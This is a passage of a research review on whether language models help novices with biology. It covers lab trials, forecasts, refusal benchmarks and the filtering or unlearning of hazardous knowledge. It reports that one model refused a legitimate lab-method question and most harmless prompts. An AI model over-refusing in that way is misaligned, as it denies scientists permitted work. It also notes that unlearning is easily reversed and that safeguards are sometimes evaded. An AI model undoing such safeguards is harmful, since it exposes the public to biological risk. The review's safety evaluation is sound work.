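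Recognising a good answer was harder. About half of the participants said they were unsure which model's answer to trust. One got contradictory answers from Claude and Gemini on a virology question and had to look elsewhere to settle it. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. When participants using models said they were 100 percent sure, they were right only about 45 percent of the time, compared with about 35 percent for equally sure participants without models.

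Some participants probably also overruled correct advice. Most said they had checked what the models told them, and Zhang and colleagues found that those who deferred to the models more tended to score higher. A novice who checks a correct answer against an article they only half understand may wrongly reject the answer. The study did not count how often this happened, and the link between deference and scores may instead reflect people deferring more on questions where the models were obviously right.

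A much larger trial in medicine measured these losses more directly. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of everyday medical problems and asked them to name relevant conditions and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the others used whatever they normally would.

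The models named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time when given the full description directly, but only 66 to 73 percent of the time, depending on the model, in conversations with participants. Fewer than 34.5 percent of the participants' final answers included a relevant condition. The models gave worse advice because of what participants told them, and participants then failed to use much of the good advice they received.

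Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important information, and the user added more later in only seven of those. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34 percent of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions in users' final lists, 39 percent were correct, so users were barely better than chance at picking out the right suggestions.

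In that trial, people without a chatbot did better at naming conditions than people with one, the opposite of what happened in biology. The medical problems were common, and most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted health website. Web searches are much less useful to a novice troubleshooting work with viruses. The participants also earned only £2.25 each, so they had little reason to spend hours questioning a model as the biology novices could. The medical trial is therefore a poor guide to the size of the loss in biology, but it shows that losses can occur when people have to describe a problem in their own words.

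A beginner with a failed experiment would also have to decide what to tell the model, whereas a test question already contains the relevant details. Scores on fixed questions could therefore overstate how much models help with real work, even when people use the models to answer the questions.

### Whether stronger models help novices more

In its summary of the biology study, Scale AI concludes that risk depends on how people use a model as well as on the model's capability. The study compared people with and without models, so it can't show how quickly uplift grows as models improve. It came closest to comparing stronger and weaker models when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 halfway through and the researchers added it to the choices. Only 11 percent of participants used it, and it made no significant difference to the results. Because so few people used it, and they had chosen it themselves,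 the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

The medical trial did assign people to different models at random. Working alone, GPT-4o chose the right course of action 65 percent of the time and Llama 3 did so 49 percent of the time. Neither group of users did significantly better than the control group, and the 16-point difference between the models largely disappeared in the users' answers.

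Novices' scores with a stronger model would depend on how much of the difference between their unaided score and the model's they gain by using it, which can be roughly estimated from 2025 results. On the full virology test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that participants used most, scored 37.6 percent alone. Novices scored 5.1 percent without models and 27.7 percent with them, so they gained 22.6 of the 32.5 points that separated them from Gemini, or about 70 percent. This figure is approximate because the novices answered only some of the test's questions. GPT-6.2 Astra scores about 61 percent. If novices using it still gained 70 percent of the difference, they would score about 44 percent, much better than in 2025, but the gap between them and the model would have grown from 10 points to 17. If they gained 90 percent, they would score about 55 percent.

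There is some reason to expect the share to rise, because a model that asks for missing information, looks things up and checks its own work leaves less for the user to get wrong. In Anthropic's virus-protocol trial, biologists using Mythos Preview made about as many critical errors as the model did alone, although these biologists had PhDs. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better models will help real users or only widen the gap. The models in both studies are now well behind the best ones, and nobody has repeated either study with their successors.

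If novices hand over the practical work, the gap between model and user could matter less. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, describes a novice who designs an experiment with a model and then has trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. The novice would not need the manual skills that people in the laboratory trial had to learn. But a novice who can't tell a good protocol from a bad one could still send the laboratory a bad one.

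## Novices using models in a physical laboratory

Laboratory work requires a novice to thaw cells, measure out liquids and notice when a culture has gone bad, whereas at a computer they can copy out a model's answer. Hong and colleagues ran the largest published trial of whether models help novices with this work. Most of the researchers work for Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in synthetic biology.

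### Eight weeks with few instructions

Between June and August 2025, 153 people attended a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 sessions of four hours each. Most were undergraduates. After the participants took a four-hour course in using language models, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 of them to work with leading models and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone.

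The participants had five tasks. The first was pipetting (measuring tiny volumes of liquid accurately). The three core tasks were cell culture (keeping human cells alive over several generations), molecular cloning (joining pieces of DNA into two specified plasmids) and producing a harmless virus that cannot replicate on its own. The last task was measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. The core tasks resemble the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but Hong and colleagues chose unrelated, low-risk materials for each one.

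Staff told participants what to achieve but not how, so they had to find a protocol, work out how to use the equipment and choose materials from a list that included useless ones. They could try each task as often as they liked and work on several at once, but they had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

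The model group could use any model from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. The models ran without safety classifiers, so a null result would be harder to attribute to refusals than in RAND's trial. GPT-5 became available to participants about two weeks before the trial ended. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' association, helped pay for the trial, but the funders had no authority over its design.

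### Success rates by task

The table gives the percentage of each group that succeeded. The ratio is the success rate with models divided by the rate without them.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 77.6 | 81.8 | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55.3 | 68.8 | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4 | 15.6 | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
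| Virus production | 11.8 | 18.2 | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 6.6 | 10.4 | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6 | 5.2 | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

Hong and colleagues chose completion of all three core tasks as their main measure before the trial began. A one-sided test for a benefit gave a p-value of 0.759.

Models seemed to help most clearly with cell culture, where the gap was 13.6 points (p = 0.059, just above the usual threshold). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7 percent of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5 percent of those without (p = 0.025). This second result is weaker evidence than its p-value suggests, because Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without correcting for multiple comparisons, and leaving out people who dropped out can upset the balance that random assignment creates.

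People with models also succeeded at cell culture faster, taking about 33 days on average compared with 39 for the internet group, if everyone who never succeeded is counted as having taken the whole trial. They typically made three attempts at it, compared with four for the internet group, and five attempts at pipetting, compared with eight.

### A pooled estimate of 1.42

Nine completions of the core sequence are too few to show much about the effect of language models, but the five tasks together produced several hundred successes and failures. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined these in a single statistical model that accounted for differences in task difficulty and participant skill, and used the results for each task to inform the estimates for the others. They estimated that people with language models would succeed 1.42 times as often as people without them on a typical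 task of this kind.

The 95 percent credible interval around that estimate runs from 0.74 to 2.62. Given the data and the assumptions behind the calculation, there is a 95 percent probability that the true success rate with models is between about three-quarters and a little over two and a half times the rate with only the internet. If 20 percent of people would succeed with only the internet, the best estimate for people with models is 28 percent, but anything from 15 to 52 percent is plausible. The probability that models help at all is 85.5 percent.

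Hong and colleagues emphasise the upper end because it makes a very large benefit from the models of mid-2025 unlikely. This is the trial's most useful finding, and it is stronger than "no significant difference". But they devised the analysis after seeing how few people had finished. The analysis also assumes that models affect the different tasks in broadly similar ways. The raw results give some reason to doubt that, because models appeared to help with cell culture but not with cloning.

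The same method gives a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, although the raw ratio was 0.79. With only four completions in one group and five in the other, the estimate depends heavily on how participants did on each task.

#### Progress short of success

Many participants made progress on tasks they never finished. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, such as requesting the right materials or growing one healthy generation of cells, and counted how many people completed each. The model group was ahead on 21 of the 22 steps, all except the final step in cloning.

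This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the 21 steps are not independent. Anyone who completes the fifth step of a task has also completed the first four, so an early lead tends to carry through. A better summary is the probability that models helped people get further, which Hong and colleagues estimated at between 81 and 96 percent for each task. The results suggest that models helped more beginners start and make progress, but there was no sign that more of them finished the whole sequence.

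### The case that hands-on skill is the barrier

Some readers concluded from the trial that beginners fail because they lack tacit knowledge. The models in the trial included o3, which had outscored 94 percent of virologists on written troubleshooting questions. If a model with that much knowledge didn't help people finish, a more knowledgeable one might not either. On this view, beginners would still contaminate their cells even if models scored 100 percent on every virology test.

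The participants' experience gives this argument some support. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a video may teach sterile technique, or what healthy cells look like, better than text. Between weeks two and eight, people with models also became less confident that the models helped, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

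Those who used the models most did not clearly do better at cell culture. This is weak evidence, because the data are consistent with anything from a moderate disadvantage to a large benefit. Hong and colleagues report that 40 percent of the model group never uploaded a picture, which is how a beginner would normally show a model a failed experiment. Their count excludes Claude, so the true share could be lower. Even so, many people probably did not get all the help the models could give.

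*Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, by Hall, describes a similar pattern among professionals. A 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the lab.

#### The pilot at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, by Romero-Severson and colleagues, describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a wet lab. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. They had three days to put a supplied plasmid into harmless bacteria, get the bacteria to make a protein and prepare a sample for testing.

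On the first attempt, three of the five people in the o1 group finished, compared with one of the five in the internet group. If o1 made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people in the o1 group and three in the internet group had finished. Tests confirmed the protein in three samples from the o1 group and two from the internet group. Staff helped people who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap between the groups.

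The researchers' observations in the laboratory are more informative than the scores. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice, which repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this, but volunteers then complained that reading its long, detailed answers slowed the experiment. More biological knowledge would not have fixed either problem, but better vision and shorter answers might, and both depend on general improvements in models.

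Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that such studies should focus on recording where and how people go wrong, because people vary too much for testing for statistical significance to be worthwhile. This goes too far, since without a comparison nobody can tell whether a model helps. But Active Site's trial did turn out to need the kind of record they recommend.

#### Which tasks people failed

More than half of the internet-only group succeeded at cell culture, which suggests that hands-on skill was not the main barrier. If it had been, cell culture should have been one of the hardest tasks, because it depends on keeping everything sterile and judging cells by eye, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. Hong and colleagues write that the success rate was much higher than they had anticipated, although their planning figure of 53 percent was almost exactly right.

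The trial's planners were badly wrong about cloning. They assumed that 58.5 percent of people would succeed with the internet and 85.5 percent with models, the largest gain they expected on any core task. The actual figures were 18.4 and 15.6 percent. Before any bench work, cloning requires people to compare DNA sequences on a computer and work out which pieces fit together, and the planners had reasonably expected models to be good at this.

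### Wrong advice on the cloning task

In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND published a reanalysis of the model group's work on this task. Participants had to choose the right pieces from a set of 17 and a suitable way to join them. A person with the sequences and some training could solve this on paper.

Of the 77 people in the model group, 60 requested materials, and Hong and colleagues recorded 56 of those as requesting the correct ones. Many of the 56 had asked for several pieces of DNA, with the correct ones among them. Only 12 made both plasmids, which made it look as if the other 44 had chosen the right DNA but failed at the lab work. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore went through the participants' notebooks to see which pieces each person had used in their last attempt.

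| Outcome in the model group | People |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces of DNA | 27 |
| Used the right pieces but the wrong method | 4 |
| Made workable choices but failed at the bench | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 29 people who reached the bench with choices that could have worked, 12 (41 percent) succeeded. On the original count, the success rate at the bench would have been 12 out of 56, or 21 percent. Wrong choices caused more failures (31) than later problems did (17).

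The conversations help explain the wrong choices, because models often recommended the wrong pieces of DNA or the wrong method. Hong and colleagues had noticed the same problem in their own review. People with models asked for their first materials sooner than people without them, but were no quicker to ask for the correct ones. Confident wrong answers may even have slowed some of them down. In the internet group, which had no advice from a model, 14 of 76 people finished the task, slightly more than in the model group.

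The reanalysis weakens but does not eliminate the case that hands-on skill was the main barrier. Seventeen of the 29 people who made workable choices still failed, so even perfect advice would probably have left most of the group without the plasmids. The 41 percent success rate among these 29 may also overstate how well everyone else would have done. People who made workable choices may have been generally more careful, and Rodriguez and colleagues accept that nobody can know how the others would have done with the right pieces.

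If those 31 people had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same rate, about 25 of the 77 (32 percent) would have finished, compared with 18 percent in the internet group. So bad advice could have hidden a substantial benefit on this one task.

SecureBio has a stake in the argument. It builds benchmarks whose practical relevance the trial seemed to undermine, and it had already published an essay by Jia and colleagues against the idea of a tacit knowledge barrier. But the counts come from what participants wrote in their notebooks, so they are hard to dismiss. They also fit the essay's distinction between manual techniques and harder judgements, since most participants did learn to pipette and keep cells alive.

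### How 2026 models handle the same problem

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that had misled participants on these questions, and that they recommend the right pieces of DNA and the right method.

The newer models also cope much better with poor prompts, which may matter more than the gain in accuracy. Experts can make up for a weak model by asking precise questions, but beginners often don't know which details are relevant. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, many users left out something important in their first message.

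None of this yet shows that more people would succeed. Rodriguez and colleagues tested what models recommend, and a participant would still have to believe the recommendation, follow it and do the bench work. Choosing pieces of DNA is also similar to the computer tasks that agents already do well, such as writing programs for a laboratory robot, so improvement at it is weak evidence that models have become better at telling a beginner why their cells are dying.

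No laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published, though Active Site has said it intends to repeat its own trial. Meanwhile, researchers can follow progress with little effort by putting the questions from the 2025 conversations to each new model. Romero-Severson and colleagues had similarly proposed running one large trial, finding exactly where models helped or failed, and turning those moments into tests.

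### Three tasks that must all succeed

The trial's main measure was demanding because a participant who failed any one core task failed altogether. A simplified example shows how such a measure responds to progress. It assumes that a project has three independent tasks and that a person has the same chance of success at each. The last column gives the number of people in a group of 77 who would complete all three.

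| Chance at each task | Chance of completing all three | People finishing, out of 77 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 1 |
| 40% | 6% | 5 |
| 60% | 22% | 17 |
| 80% | 51% | 39 |

Each row adds 20 points to the chance of success at a single task, but the chance of finishing all the tasks rises by about 6 points, then 15, then 30. Someone who ran a trial at each stage would see almost no change at first and then a steep rise, even though models' help with each task had grown steadily. Participants in the Active Site trial were near the bottom of this curve, because fewer than one in five succeeded at cloning or at virus production.

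The trial also shows where the example is too simple. People had to succeed at cell culture before trying to produce the virus, so anyone who succeeded at both cloning and virus production had completed the core sequence. If success at those two steps had been unrelated, about two people in each group would have managed both. Four did in the group with models, and five in the group without. Some people are evidently better at laboratory work in general, or more persistent.

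Such links between tasks make the curve less steep. In the extreme case, the same people succeed at every task, so if 40 percent succeed at each one, 40 percent finish the project, and the completion rate rises in step with the success rate on individual tasks. Real projects fall somewhere between this case and fully independent tasks.

A late surge also requires every task to improve. If virus production stays at 18 percent because it depends on skills that text can't teach, no more than 18 percent of people will finish, however much models help with the other two tasks. In practice, the dispute over tacit knowledge is about whether the success rate on one such task will stay low. The cloning results show that bad advice partly caused at least one apparent bottleneck. Nobody has published a similar breakdown for virus production, so it is unclear how many of the failures there came from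 poor manual skill rather than from what people had read.

### What forecasters expected

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they came out. The group included 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions.

| Group | Predicted, internet only | Predicted, with models |
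|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The figures for each group are medians. The virologists' estimates were the least accurate, and they overestimated how well novices would do both with and without models. They may have forgotten how hard the work was when they started. But there were so few virologists that their error could be partly due to chance.

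The respondents also estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause a major disease outbreak in 2028. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 who answered a second survey lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a later trial in which 25 percent succeeded with models and 5 percent without, the median rose to 0.7 percent. The respondents treated laboratory trials as relevant but far from decisive evidence about the risk.

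The respondents expected slow progress. Their median forecast was that 7 percent of the model group would complete the core tasks in a repeat with 2026 models, rising to 11 percent in 2030. These forecasts may be too low, because the respondents made them before the reanalysis showed how much of the failure in cloning came from mistakes that newer models avoid. Parry and colleagues also note that models have tended to beat forecasters' expectations on benchmarks.

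### What it would take to repeat the trial

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, described its lessons in a personal post for METR. The trial cost $1.9 million, more than the roughly $400,000 he estimates for the Virology Capabilities Test but less than the $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. He thinks the main obstacle is finding good people to run such trials, since this one occupied a team of four for over a year.

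The pace of AI development is another difficulty. Developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four leading models came out while the trial was running. Righetti suggests running a trial perhaps twice a year, rather than for every release, to check whether benchmarks still predict what people can do, and relying on the benchmarks in between. This works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release, which it can't do once anyone can download the model.

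He adds that most of the costs are fixed, so giving participants another model is simple. That holds if participants can choose freely among models, as they did in 2025. To test whether a stronger model helps people more than a weaker one, researchers would need a separate, large group for each. If 6.6 percent of people succeed without models, a trial would need roughly 250 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. With about 76 per group, as in 2025, it would have a similar chance of detecting a rise of 15 percentage points.

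Researchers could learn more from the same number of participants by dividing the work into segments that everyone attempts, even after failing an earlier one, as Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend. In Active Site's trial, participants who never succeeded at cell culture couldn't try virus production, so the trial yielded less information about the later task than it might have.

#### The missing trials with experienced biologists

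Righetti also wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts. No published laboratory trial appears to have compared experienced biologists working with and without a model. The closest is OpenAI and Red Queen Bio's experiment on molecular cloning, which had no comparison group.

Trials with experts would be harder to run because skilled biologists are more difficult to recruit than students, and original research has no obvious measure of success. Work closer to real threats would also need stricter oversight.

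The results for beginners are a poor guide to what trials with experienced biologists would find. An experienced biologist already knows how to handle cells, can give a model the relevant details and is more likely to spot a wrong piece of DNA before using it. A model could therefore help an expert considerably even if it hardly helped a beginner. But experts also have less to learn, and most of them would succeed at a routine task like cloning without a model. They would be more likely to benefit by working faster or taking on harder projects, which a count of completed tasks would not measure.

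## Withholding or removing biological knowledge while general capability rises

Most models have learned biology along with everything else, so their biology scores have risen with their general capability. A developer can weaken that connection by withholding or removing knowledge. To withhold it, the developer trains the model to refuse certain questions or adds a filter that blocks the question or the answer. This leaves the knowledge in the model but keeps it from the public. To remove knowledge, the developer keeps hazardous text out of the training data or trains a finished model to unlearn the hazardous material. Removal, if it works, would show that a model can become more capable in general without becoming better at dangerous biology.

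### How much models refuse

SecureBio measures withholding with *BioTIER*, a test of 542 prompts written by 15 specialists with PhDs. Of these, 249 concern a narrow range of potentially catastrophic topics, which SecureBio thinks no ordinary user should get help with. Another 149 concern dual-use research that verified scientists may need. The other 144 are harmless, though many are close to the boundary, such as general questions about virology or laboratory safety. Each model gets two scores, the share of the 398 hazardous prompts it refuses and the share of the 144 harmless prompts it answers, so a model that refused everything would get zero on the second.

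SecureBio gave the test to 52 models between April and July 2026. They refused between 5.6 and 96.4 percent of the hazardous prompts, and newer models usually refused more than older ones from the same company:

- Google's Gemini 2.5 models refused about 9 to 12 percent, and the Gemini 3 models about 45 to 54 percent.
- OpenAI's GPT-4 series refused about 11 to 26 percent, and the GPT-5 series about 47 to 73 percent.
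- Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused 28.1 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4 percent.

A more capable model can give the public much less help with hazardous questions if it refuses more of them. Suppose an older model can answer 40 percent of a set of hazardous questions correctly but refuses 10 percent of the set, while its successor can answer 60 percent correctly but refuses 95 percent. If refusals are unrelated to how hard a question is, users get correct answers to 36 percent of the questions from the older model and 3 percent from the newer one.

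Refusal rates depend on developers' decisions and don't necessarily rise with capability. Anthropic, for example, puts its strongest safeguards on its most capable models. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 41.1 percent of hazardous prompts, while the larger Claude models refused more than 90 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused less often than GPT-5.4 (67.2 percent compared with 73.3), although it did better on the Virology Capabilities Test than any model SecureBio had tested before. Every model with downloadable weights refused less than half of the prompts.

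A high refusal score is also limited evidence of safety. SecureBio counts an answer as help if it contains what the user asked for, whether or not the information is correct. The test doesn't cover long conversations, languages other than English, or deliberate attempts to get around safeguards, which sometimes succeed. One company's strict refusals protect the public only if equally capable models elsewhere refuse too. The most permissive model in the study answered 95 percent of the hazardous prompts at least some of the time.

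### Refusals that change after release

SecureBio retested four of the models in July with the same prompts and marking, and three had changed substantially. It has since begun testing models regularly and has published early results in *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026).

| Model | Period in 2026 | Hazardous prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | May to July | 45.5% → 73.5% | little change |
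| GPT-5.5 | May to July | 67.2% → 52.3% | little change |
| Grok 4.20 | May to July | 80.2% → 68.0% | little change |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May to July | 94.9% → 95.0% | little change |
| Grok 4.7 | early October to early November | 88.5% → about 80% | slight rise |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 29 to November 5 | about 99%, little change | 37.3% → 56.7% |

Filters outside the models seem to explain the clearest changes. In May, none of Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals came from a filter, but by July nearly all did. SecureBio also traced the autumn changes in Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 to filters. A company can adjust a filter without retraining the model, so the answers the public gets can change within a week while the model's ability stays the same.

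Opus 5.5 is the best example of a highly capable model that gives the public little help. It shares the top of SecureBio's virology chart with GPT-6.2 Astra, but in late October it failed to answer nearly two-thirds of the harmless prompts. The heavily safeguarded Claude models in the original study had answered 76 to 89 percent of them. Anthropic said in November that it had been working to reduce such false alarms, which fits the improvement SecureBio recorded.

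In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), the biologists Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked several models to research a method for removing human cells from patient samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Its predecessor, Opus 5, wrote a report that Quick marked at 75 percent, and four models with downloadable weights scored between 60 and 85 percent. This was only one question, but a biologist who had upgraded to Opus 5.5 would have got no answer to it.

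A company can also withhold its best model's biological knowledge by sending biology questions to a weaker model. Forkast reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passes questions about virology and drug design to the less capable Opus 5.

Two tests of the same model can give very different results. In *RefusalBench*, which also measures refusals in biology, nine models refused at least 95 percent of the clearly dangerous prompts. Grok 4.20 refused 3 percent of the harmless prompts, and Kimi K2.6 refused 91 percent. In SecureBio's test, however, Kimi K2.6 answered almost every harmless prompt and refused fewer than 30 percent of the hazardous ones. Different prompts alone can hardly explain a gap this large, so how the testers accessed or ran the model probably matters too.

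GPT-5.6 Sol did well on all of SecureBio's biology tests with OpenAI's filters switched off, so none of this is evidence that the models know less. But refusals may have a larger effect on what ordinary users can achieve than a year of improvement in the models' virology performance.

### Training a finished model to forget

When Li and colleagues introduced WMDP in 2024, they also published RMU, a method for removing the knowledge that WMDP measures. RMU trains a finished model further on hazardous text, where it pushes the model's internal activity towards random noise, and on other text, where it keeps the activity as it was. If this works, the model loses the hazardous knowledge and keeps its other abilities.

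Later research found that this loss was easy to reverse. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compared RMU with leaving the unwanted text out of training from the start. At first, the RMU models seemed to have less of the unwanted knowledge than the filtered models, but what they had lost was much easier to restore. In the largest models, it was 13 times easier to restore than with the best form of filtering, and the gap grew with model size.

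Unlearning of this kind withholds knowledge more than it removes it, because most of the knowledge evidently stays in the model in some form. This matters most for models that anyone can download, since the developer can't repair a safeguard that someone else has undone.

### Leaving hazardous text out of the training data

The most direct way to test whether biology performance must track general capability is to train two models in the same way, one with hazardous biology in its training text and one without. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), using 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on 550 billion tokens.

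The researchers first listed terms common in papers on hazardous biology. Their stronger filter dropped every document containing at least two of these terms, which removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36 percent in a final stage that used higher-quality text. In the final stage, a gentler version also used a small language model to review the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones, so it removed only 4.96 percent of that stage's documents. The filtering increased the computation required by less than 1 percent.

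The effect was hard to measure. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on the biology part of WMDP, compared with 25 percent for random guessing and only about 50 percent for the unfiltered model. They therefore made two stricter versions of the test. The first kept only the 868 questions that at least one of three other models failed to answer from the options alone. In the second, the model rated each possible answer to 1,076 questions without seeing the alternatives.

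Filtering lowered scores on both versions, and reduced them to chance on the version that doesn't show the answer choices. Scores on tests of general knowledge, reading and everyday reasoning did not noticeably fall. Two models of the same size and with the same amount of training thus had similar general capability but very different knowledge of hazardous biology. At this scale, the link between general capability and that knowledge results from what developers include in the training text.

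*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, an Anthropic study from the same month, found a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. They describe their model only as medium-sized and don't give the share of text they removed. The model's score on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so the margin above chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, which is the one-third reduction that Anthropic reported. Scores in general knowledge, natural science, code and prose did not fall significantly, and mathematics results were noisy.

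The unfiltered model in Anthropic's study had little hazardous knowledge to remove, and the filter may also have missed a good deal of hazardous text. Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best at recognising harmful documents in a test on artificial examples. Yet when they added it as a second check on real training text, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than a model trained without filtering. Deciding what counts as hazardous text is evidently a difficult part of filtering.

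Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had removed harmful material, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the training text of its 2025 open-weight model, and had hinted at some filtering for GPT-4o. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies reveal very little about their filtering. GPT-4o still matched the median virologist on the Virology Capabilities Test, so any filtering did not remove most of its practical virology knowledge.

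### Whether filtering would work on larger models

These models are tiny by current standards. A model that scores 50 percent on WMDP is far behind every model that Shanghai AI Lab tested in 2025. A larger model might learn a subject from the few documents that a filter misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether larger models that learn more from each example need more extensive filtering.

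Experiments from 2026 give some reason for optimism because filtering had a bigger effect on larger models, whether it removed whole documents or only individual words and phrases. Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. When they removed words and phrases, their largest model did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. Removing whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the compute.

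Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They suggest that a small model predicts any text mostly from general features of language, which it can learn from other text, while a larger model also learns the details of each subject, which filtering removes.

This evidence bears less on virology than it seems to. In the experiments that varied model size, Roland and colleagues kept virology and removed cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language. Their online summary describes virology as the removed subject, but the paper's description of the set-up makes clear that they kept it. They removed virology only in tests at 800 million parameters, where they averaged the results over several subjects. They also measured how well models predict text, not how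 well they answer questions or help in a laboratory.

Another experiment at that size shows that filtering depends heavily on finding the hazardous text. When half of the training text had no labels and the filter treated it as harmless, the filtered models did as well on the removed subjects as an unfiltered model 85 percent of the way through its training. A company filtering trillions of words will probably label them better than that, but it will still miss some hazardous text.

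Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, provide a closer test in biology, though with specialised protein models and not general ones. They removed viral proteins from the training data and measured how well models of different sizes predicted the effects of mutations. The score is a correlation with laboratory results. Between the smallest model (8 million parameters) and the largest (3 billion), it rose as follows:

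| Proteins | Gain without filtering | Gain with filtering | Share of the gain that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 | 36% |
| Other | 0.232 | 0.231 | 99% |

The filtered models got almost all the usual benefit of greater size on ordinary proteins and about a third of it on viral ones. Filtering weakened the link between model size and performance on viruses but did not eliminate it, since some of what a model learns from other proteins also applies to viral ones. The viral figure is an average. Most of the loss came from a single family of viruses, and some other families showed almost none.

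Filtering can also be undone. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to attempts to restore the knowledge as models with earlier safeguards, but not immune. Maiwald and colleagues found that undoing the filtering took more resources as model size grew, but the amount remained modest even for their largest model.

### Knowledge a model can look up or work out

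A model that never learned a fact can still use it if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with each question, because filtering had left intact the general reading skill they needed. An agent that can search the web could find such papers itself.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the information, a person could find it directly, so the model adds little. This is persuasive for a single fact, but less so for a long project, where a beginner may not know what to search for or how to combine the results. Finding the right paper can be a large part of such work, as the long virology task in the trial by Zhang and colleagues suggested, and a filtered agent that is good at searching could still do that.

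A related worry is that a model with stronger reasoning might rebuild missing knowledge from the harmless biology it did learn. In an online discussion of the work by Roland and colleagues, one commenter accepted that an advanced model might derive dangerous instructions if a user supplied a large amount of virology text. But the commenter argued that this would take more computing than if the model already knew the subject, and that a company could monitor the text and step in. The company cannot do this when people run the model on their own machines.

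How much missing knowledge a model could recover by reasoning probably depends on the kind of knowledge. A model cannot work out the result of an experiment it has never read about unless something else it knows implies that result. Reasoning can help more with finding the fault in a failed procedure, because general principles often narrow down the possibilities. This fits Shanghai AI Lab's finding that reasoning helped much more with repairing procedures than with WMDP. The filtering experiments with general models measured recall or text prediction and did not test troubleshooting by models trained to reason, so they may have tested filtering where it works best.

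### The cost to useful biology

Filtering could also make models less useful to doctors and vaccine researchers. Rathi and Radford found that removing medical content made models slightly worse at biology but not at more distant subjects. O'Brien and colleagues found little side damage when they checked high-school and college biology, but they left virology out of that check because its questions overlapped so much with the hazardous ones. Their finding therefore doesn't cover legitimate virology, the field most likely to suffer.

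Removing less text would protect more research, and SecureBio's *BioTIER* recommends that developers remove only the most dangerous of its three categories. But a narrow filter leaves in related biology, and a model might use it to work out what was removed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. Broader filters may therefore be safer, but they would also hinder more research.

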